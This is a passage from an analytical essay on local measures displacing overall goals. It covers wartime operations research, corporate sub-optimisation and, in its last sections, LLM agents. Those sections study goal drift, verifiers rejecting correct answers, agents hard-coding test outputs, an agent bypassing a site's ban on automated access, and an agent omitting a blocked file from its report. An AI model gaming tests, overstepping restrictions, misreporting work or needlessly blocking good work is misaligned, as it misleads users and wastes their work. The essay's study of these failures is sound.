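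Cases outside the laboratory are harder to judge because records tend to give results without reasons. A team's benchmark score, for example, doesn't show whether each subagent did its own part well.

### Guns that hit few aircraft

*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes a dispute over whether to put anti-aircraft guns on British merchant ships early in the Second World War. Aircraft had seriously damaged many of these ships in the Mediterranean, and some ships were given guns and crews. But the guns were expensive, other forces needed them, and the merchant crews, who had little training, shot down the attacker in only about 4% of attacks. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth installing, and the authorities came close to deciding that they were not.

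Analysts then compared ships that had fired their guns with ships that had no guns or had not used them. In low-level attacks, bombing was considerably less accurate against ships that fired, and those ships were considerably more likely to escape. The same was true of dive-bombing. Morse and Kimball reckoned that the guns were well worth installing if they more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk, and they report that the figures settled the dispute in the guns' favour.

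To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 attacks would sink 20 unarmed ships, and that gunfire would halve those losses and bring down 4 aircraft. Counting only the aircraft shot down would leave out the guns' main benefit, which is the 10 ships saved.

Everyone in this dispute knew that the guns were there to protect ships. Sending them elsewhere made sense if they were judged by aircraft shot down, but not if they were judged by ships saved. The case therefore passes the test, except that the analysts intervened in time to prevent a decision based on the wrong measure. The comparison may also overstate how much the guns helped, because ships that never fired may have been taken by surprise, and a pilot who surprises a ship can probably aim better regardless of its guns.

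The same difficulty arises when one part of a defence changes how well another part works. *Inadequacy of Cost per 'Kill' as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) accepts cost per enemy "kill" as a suitable measure in many situations where the parts do not affect each other, but argues that it can mislead when they do. For instance, a gun that forces bombers to climb may destroy none of them and still drive them towards the fighters, which would then get credit for kills that the gun made possible.

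### Nets that worked and still cost too much

Morse and Kimball's next example went the other way. To protect merchant ships from submarines in the Atlantic, engineers designed nets that hung from booms along the ship's side. The nets stopped about 85% of electric torpedoes but only 20% of air-propelled ones. German submarines carried roughly 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, and the nets covered about 75% of the ship:

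0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 20% = 59%

59% × 75% ≈ 44%

A net that stops 44% of torpedoes seems well worth having, and about 600 ships carried nets by the time there was enough experience to check whether they were worthwhile.

Of those ships, 25 had been torpedoed, 10 of them with their nets out. The analysts expected that seven or eight of the 10 would have sunk without nets. They concluded that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes, which is close to the number expected from the 44% figure. But fitting the nets had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes were worth, even before counting maintenance. The nets also slowed the ships, so voyages took longer and used more fuel. The analysts recommended fitting no more nets.

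The estimate of how well a net stops torpedoes was about right, judging by only ten ships. But it assumed that a torpedo was already heading for a ship with its net out, which was rare. Only about 4% of the ships fitted with nets were torpedoed, and at least 12 of those 25 did not have their nets in use. If all 25 had used them with the same success, the savings would have been two and a half times as large, enough to cover the cost of fitting the nets but perhaps not the upkeep and lost time. The value of a net therefore depended on whether the ship's master chose to use it, and he had some reason not to because it slowed the ship.

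Whether this case passes the test depends on what people could have known beforehand. The price and the loss of speed were known, and the programme had opponents from the start. It would have been harder to predict how few ships would encounter a torpedo while their nets were deployed. Some of the waste looks like the result of a local measure displacing the goal, and some looks like the result of an honest forecast that proved wrong.

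### Putting different missions in the same unit

Merchant ships were also the common unit for comparing ways to use aircraft against submarines. The figures come from the waters around Britain in the last six months of 1942. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

| Use of aircraft | Direct result | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat | Fewer losses than in threatened convoys without air escort | About 30 |
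| Escorting every convoy all the time | The same protection, but submarines threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time | About 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | Half a submarine sunk, others delayed by a month in total | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing submarine bases | No submarines sunk, but 15 submarine-months lost over 1,100 sorties | About 1 |

The last column converts sunk submarines and lost patrol time into ships. An average submarine on patrol sank 0.8 ships a month, so 15 lost months were worth 12 ships, or about one per 100 sorties. Morse and Kimball valued a sunk submarine at six to eight ships, depending on whether one counts the ships it would have sunk or the time the Germans needed to train a new crew. Half a submarine is therefore worth three or four ships, and the delays add about one more.

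An analyst who counted only submarines sunk would have given the bombing of bases no credit. A squadron judged that way might also have chosen to fly over the Bay of Biscay rather than protect a threatened convoy, even though its flights could save about six times as many ships at the convoy. Converting each mission's results into ships saved corrects this by crediting the mission with its effect on shipping.

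These averages don't mean that every aircraft should have escorted convoys. Morse and Kimball would have sent the first few aircraft to threatened convoys and, if more were available, some of those to the bay. They add that bombers borrowed from other work could attack the bases but could not do the other two jobs. A low average matters less when the aircraft have no better use that day.

### Convoys and the level above

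The best-known treatment of these problems is *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) by Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Hitch argued that the usefulness of operations research depends on choosing the right measure of success, and that analysts had usually chosen the first plausible measure that came to mind.

According to Morse and Kimball, an attack on a wartime convoy sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small, so larger convoys lost a smaller percentage of their ships. If an attack sinks 3 ships either way, a convoy of 30 loses 10% of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses 5%. Someone who looked only at ships lost per attack would miss this difference and conclude that size didn't matter. The analysts recommended larger convoys on the basis of the percentage lost, and the authority in charge of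 convoys tried them and confirmed the prediction.

Even the percentage lost is a local measure, because the convoys existed to move cargo. *ASW Part II*, a report on wartime anti-submarine measures, makes this point about the whole campaign: "Antisubmarine warfare is not an end in itself". If ships dodged every submarine, few would be lost, but they would sail so much more slowly that the submarines would still have hindered the movement of cargo.

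Larger convoys could have had the same drawback if ships had to wait longer for them to assemble and unload. For example, a fleet of 100 ships with no replacements might halve its losses by sailing in larger convoys but have time for one fewer crossing each year.

| | Small convoys | Large convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Ships lost per crossing | 2% | 1% |
| Crossings per year | 10 | 9 |
| Cargoes delivered in one year | 896 | 856 |
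| Ships left after one year | 82 | 91 |
| Cargoes delivered in two years | 1,629 | 1,638 |

In these invented figures, small convoys deliver more in the first year, but large ones have overtaken them by the end of the second because more ships survive. Neither the percentage of ships lost nor a single year's deliveries would be enough to choose between them. Morse and Kimball knew that safety was not enough, and they say the analysts had to understand how ships behaved in port and in convoy before they could be confident that larger convoys would do no harm elsewhere.

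In the convoy case, a poor measure could easily have displaced the goal but, by Morse and Kimball's account, did not. They were writing to show what operations research could do, so their book contains more successes than failures. Their examples are good evidence that the wrong measure can persuade intelligent people, but we can't reliably infer from them how often people end up following it.

Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, took a similar example to its extremes. Suppose the navy judges a screen of escort ships by its probability of keeping submarines out. The surest way to keep them out is to leave all the ships in harbour. If the rules forbid that, the answer seems to be extremely dense screens, but the navy could then form only a few and may be unable to protect enough shipping to supply the war. Another rule could prevent this too, but Hitch took the need to keep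 adding rules as a sign that the measure was wrong.

This was a thought experiment about a proposed measure, so it doesn't count as a documented case. Hitch thought analysts could advise on escorts without first solving the whole war. He explained that the point of his 1953 article was that they could cut a problem down to a workable size if their measure was consistent with the objective at the level above, which here was the flow of shipping across the Atlantic.

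He also warned against finding the best formation for attack, then the best for defence, and somehow combining the two. He compared this to putting the averages of two variables into a formula and expecting the result to be the formula's average. Jones made this mistake with his rain ticket when he multiplied the chance of rain by the average value of a convertible.

An analyst must know the higher level's objective to check a lower-level measure against it. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, concluded that analysts often cannot help with low-level decisions unless they also work on high-level ones.

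### Departments that chase a ratio

McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, applied Hitch's argument to companies. A sales department might try to maximise sales per dollar of selling expense, or a foreman might try to have as few rejects as possible each month. Either goal could reduce the company's profit. McKean was especially suspicious of ratios as measures.

Suppose a sales department spends 10 on its best customers and brings in 100 after production costs. Spending another 10 on less eager customers would bring in 60 more.

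| Selling expense | Brought in | Brought in per unit of expense | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 160 | 8 | 140 |

A department judged by the ratio stops at 10 and gives up a profit of 50. McKean held that the right general measure is gains minus costs, although deciding which gains and costs to include is still hard. For example, a delivery department with its own trucks may give the sales department free advertising but raise other departments' freight costs.

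Unlike McKean's hypothetical companies, the merchandising firm that Morse and Kimball mention was real. It sent its advertising mostly to customers who were already satisfied. Sales to them looked excellent, but these customers might have bought just as much without the advertising, so the sales were a doubtful measure of its value. The firm had begun to study whether advertising to former customers and people who had never bought from it would be a better use of the money. Until it knew, nobody could say whether its choice was wrong for the company as a whole.

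McKean also describes an attempt to correct local objectives with prices. The US Navy sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of providing them free, so the units had to consider the other uses of these things. He thought that soldiers who bought their clothes from an allowance would look after them in much the way the Defense Department wanted. But he doubted that they should buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance. A soldier who economised on grenades would bear only some of the consequences, and his unit would bear the rest.

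### Executives who see their own department's problem

In all these cases, someone had already chosen a measure. Simon thought that a department can shape what its members notice even before they compare options, as he had suspected of the two men who ran Milwaukee's playgrounds. In 1958 he and DeWitt Dearborn published *Selective Perception*, an experiment in which executives read a description of a company and named its most important problem. They tended to name one in their own department's field.

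The experiment supports the claim that people asked about a whole organization may answer from the part they know best, even without the incentive of a bonus or quota. It is often treated as proof that departments pursue their own goals at the company's expense, but it doesn't show this. The executives were naming a problem, not making a decision, and a case description has no agreed right answer. The sales executives who thought the company's main problem was sales may have been correct.

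The strength of the effect seems to depend on how researchers question managers. In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated both this study and a later one by Walsh that had reached a different conclusion, and attributed the disagreement to differences in experimental procedure. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more. The links between managers' areas of experience and what they perceived were mostly negative, which suggests that experience may draw attention away from other problems more than it draws attention to familiar ones.

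If so, part of the remedy is easy. When a chief executive asks each department head for the company's biggest problem, each may name one in their own department. Asking each of them for five problems should produce more overlap, though it won't help a manager rank problems whose effects she doesn't understand.

### Agents that keep working on a finished subgoal

Language-model agents can also get stuck on one part of a task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal drift, following Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025). A temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task, so the agent takes steps that may look reasonable one at a time but contribute little. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to identify an actress from a film and then find out something else about her. Its first search identified her, but it then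 made three more searches about the film.

The agent had the full question, so it knew the overall objective. Someone pursuing that objective would have moved on after the first search. It is less clear whether the extra searches were good by the subtask's own measure. If the subgoal was to learn about the film, they were sensible, and this is a case of a subtask's measure displacing the goal. If the subgoal was to find the actress, the agent had already done that, and the extra searches were simply a mistake. The record of an agent's actions often fits both descriptions.

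Shen and colleagues tried to correct drift with a second model, which they call a steering agent. After each step, it quickly judges how much an intervention could change the final result. It reasons at length and writes advice to the first agent only if it judges that an intervention could change the result a lot.

Their method of training it comes close to answering the test's last question by experiment. They take a half-finished task, let it continue several times without help, and then let it continue several times after each of a number of different interventions. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time when left alone, and 70%, 50% and 30% of the time after three different pieces of advice. The average change, ignoring its direction, is

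(30 + 10 + 10) / 3 ≈ 17 points

The steering agent learns to rank situations by this number to identify where advice matters. Separately, it learns to favour advice that does better than the average of all four results, here 47.5%, so it would give the first two pieces of advice more often and the third less often.

The researchers compared steering with two common alternatives, planning before the work starts and verifying at the end. In each case, the same kind of model supervised a small search agent. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the agent's answers matched the correct ones, averaged over seven sets of questions.

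| Supervision | Score, untrained | Steps, untrained | Score, trained | Steps, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 6.4 | – | – |
| Planning | 43.7 | 8.0 | 45.9 | 8.8 |
| Verification | 41.6 | 7.8 | 44.9 | 6.8 |
| Steering | 44.5 | 6.5 | 49.4 | 6.2 |

The trained steering agent raised the score by 6.7 points while intervening less than once per task on average. When it intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.1 points. It also helped three other models that were not used in its training.

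These results show that advice halfway through a task can rescue it, but not that goal drift had caused the problem. The supervising model was newer and stronger than the agent it supervised, so some of its advice may have supplied better reasoning instead of correcting drift. The large gain from constant intervention makes this more likely. The comparison with planning and verification partly addresses this concern, because those methods used the same supervisor. But a supervisor that reads each search result has more information than one that gives advice only before the search begins. The agents were also far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may drift less often or in different ways.

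### Verifiers that reject good answers

An agent that checks other agents' work can harm the team by being too strict. Shen and colleagues describe a run in which a verifier repeatedly rejected correct answers from the searching agents. Each rejection started another round of revision, which takes time and can replace a good answer with a bad one. They interpret the verifier as giving too much weight to its own goal of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt.

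An invented example shows how a verifier can have good reasons, within its own subtask, to be strict. Suppose a correct final answer is worth 1 to the team, and the verifier estimates an 80% chance that the current answer is right. If it rejects that answer, the team gets one more attempt, which is right 70% of the time and subtracts 0.05 from the team's total.

accept: 0.80

reject: 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65

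The team does better if the verifier accepts. But if the verifier is judged only by the wrong answers it accepts, rejecting is always safer, however good the answer is. Its threshold should depend on how good the next attempt is likely to be, which can't be estimated from the current answer alone. If the searcher succeeded 95% of the time, a rejection would be worth 0.90, and the verifier should reject the same answer.

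A verifier can also reject a correct answer because it has misjudged the answer, and lowering the threshold for acceptance would be a poor fix for that. The probability the verifier assigned to the answer being right helps distinguish this error from a bad threshold. If it rejected the answer despite assigning it an 80% chance of being right, the threshold was at fault, whereas a 10% estimate would mean it had misjudged the answer.

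The scores in the table fit either explanation. Adding an untrained verifier lowered the average score by about a point and raised the number of steps from 6.4 to 7.8. After Shen and colleagues trained the verifier on whether the team's final answer was correct, the score rose above the unsupervised agent's and the number of steps fell to 6.8. Training may have replaced the verifier's narrow objective with the team's own, but it may also have made the verifier a better judge of answers.

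A supervising agent can also put its own subtask ahead of the team's goal. In a team of five specialised agents, Shen and colleagues let a supervisor add advice to messages between agents or send the messages back. When an untrained supervisor had to act on every message, the team's score fell from 42.5 to 35.3 and the number of steps rose from 9.2 to 24.1. With a trained supervisor, the team scored 47.8 and took 11.9 steps. An untrained supervisor that acted on only a quarter of the steps still lowered the score slightly. A supervisor added to catch lost goals therefore has a local objective of its own, and it can delay all the other agents.

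### Code that passes its tests

Programming agents usually have a clear local objective, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Suppose the warehouse asks an agent for a program that prices any parcel by volume, and supplies 20 sample parcels with the correct prices as tests. Here are three programs that would pass all 20:

| Program | New parcels priced correctly | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
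| Lists the 20 sample prices | 0 of 20 | The tests displaced the request |
| Uses the right formula but rounds large volumes wrongly | 17 of 20 | Plain error |
| Prices by weight, because somebody wrote the tests before the tariff changed | 0 of 20 | The request and the tests disagree |

The list passes the three-question test. The agent knew that the warehouse wanted to price any parcel, the list scored perfectly on the supplied measure, and anyone thinking about next week's parcels would have written a formula instead. If the warehouse had told the agent only to make the tests pass, the fault would have been in the instruction.

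The weight-based program is harder to classify because it would be the same whether the agent missed the contradiction by mistake or noticed it and followed the tests without reporting it. Only in the second case did the agent put the local measure ahead of the goal. An agent that noticed the contradiction should have reported it, since it could not satisfy both sides.

Testing with new parcels exposes the list at once, so the warehouse should keep some of its samples back. Somebody still has to read the code to identify the cause, because the weight-based program fails on new parcels just as badly. A likely cause of programs like the list is training that rewards an agent for passing tests, since the list and the formula earn the same reward. This is an inference from how such training works, and an agent might also write a list because it failed to find the formula.

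### Working around an obstacle

An agent might also meet its local objective by bypassing a restriction. Suppose the warehouse asks an agent to collect prices from five carriers, and one carrier's website prohibits automated access. The agent accesses the site anyway and completes the list.

Agents are often useful because they can work around obstacles. If one carrier's price list is unavailable, an agent should look for another copy. A restriction is different because it reflects something else that people want, which the task's measure may leave out. An agent judged only by whether it finishes will treat a restriction like any other obstacle.

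The completed list doesn't show why the agent ignored the notice. The agent may have understood the restriction and given it too little weight, in which case the example passes the test. It may have mistaken the real website for part of an exercise, which would be a factual error. Or the objective may have been badly stated, with instructions that didn't make clear that stopping was acceptable. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Cutting off the agent's internet access would prevent the harm in all three cases, but then the agent couldn't collect any prices.

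An agent that can't get past an obstacle might leave it out of its report, and the omission can matter more than the obstacle. Suppose an agent has to total the costs of twelve shipments and can't open the file for one of them. If it reports a total of 330 for eleven shipments and names the file it couldn't open, its user can supply it. If it reports only the total, she will think the twelve shipments cost less than they do. She knows less than the agent about how the work went, so she can't correct for what it leaves out.

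An agent that fails to report a missing file may have learned to favour reports that look complete, or it may have wrongly judged that the user would not care about one missing file. Its user could learn more by telling it to list whatever blocked its work. If it then named the file, it could evidently recognise an obstacle and report it when told to, but the reason for the earlier omission would still be unclear.
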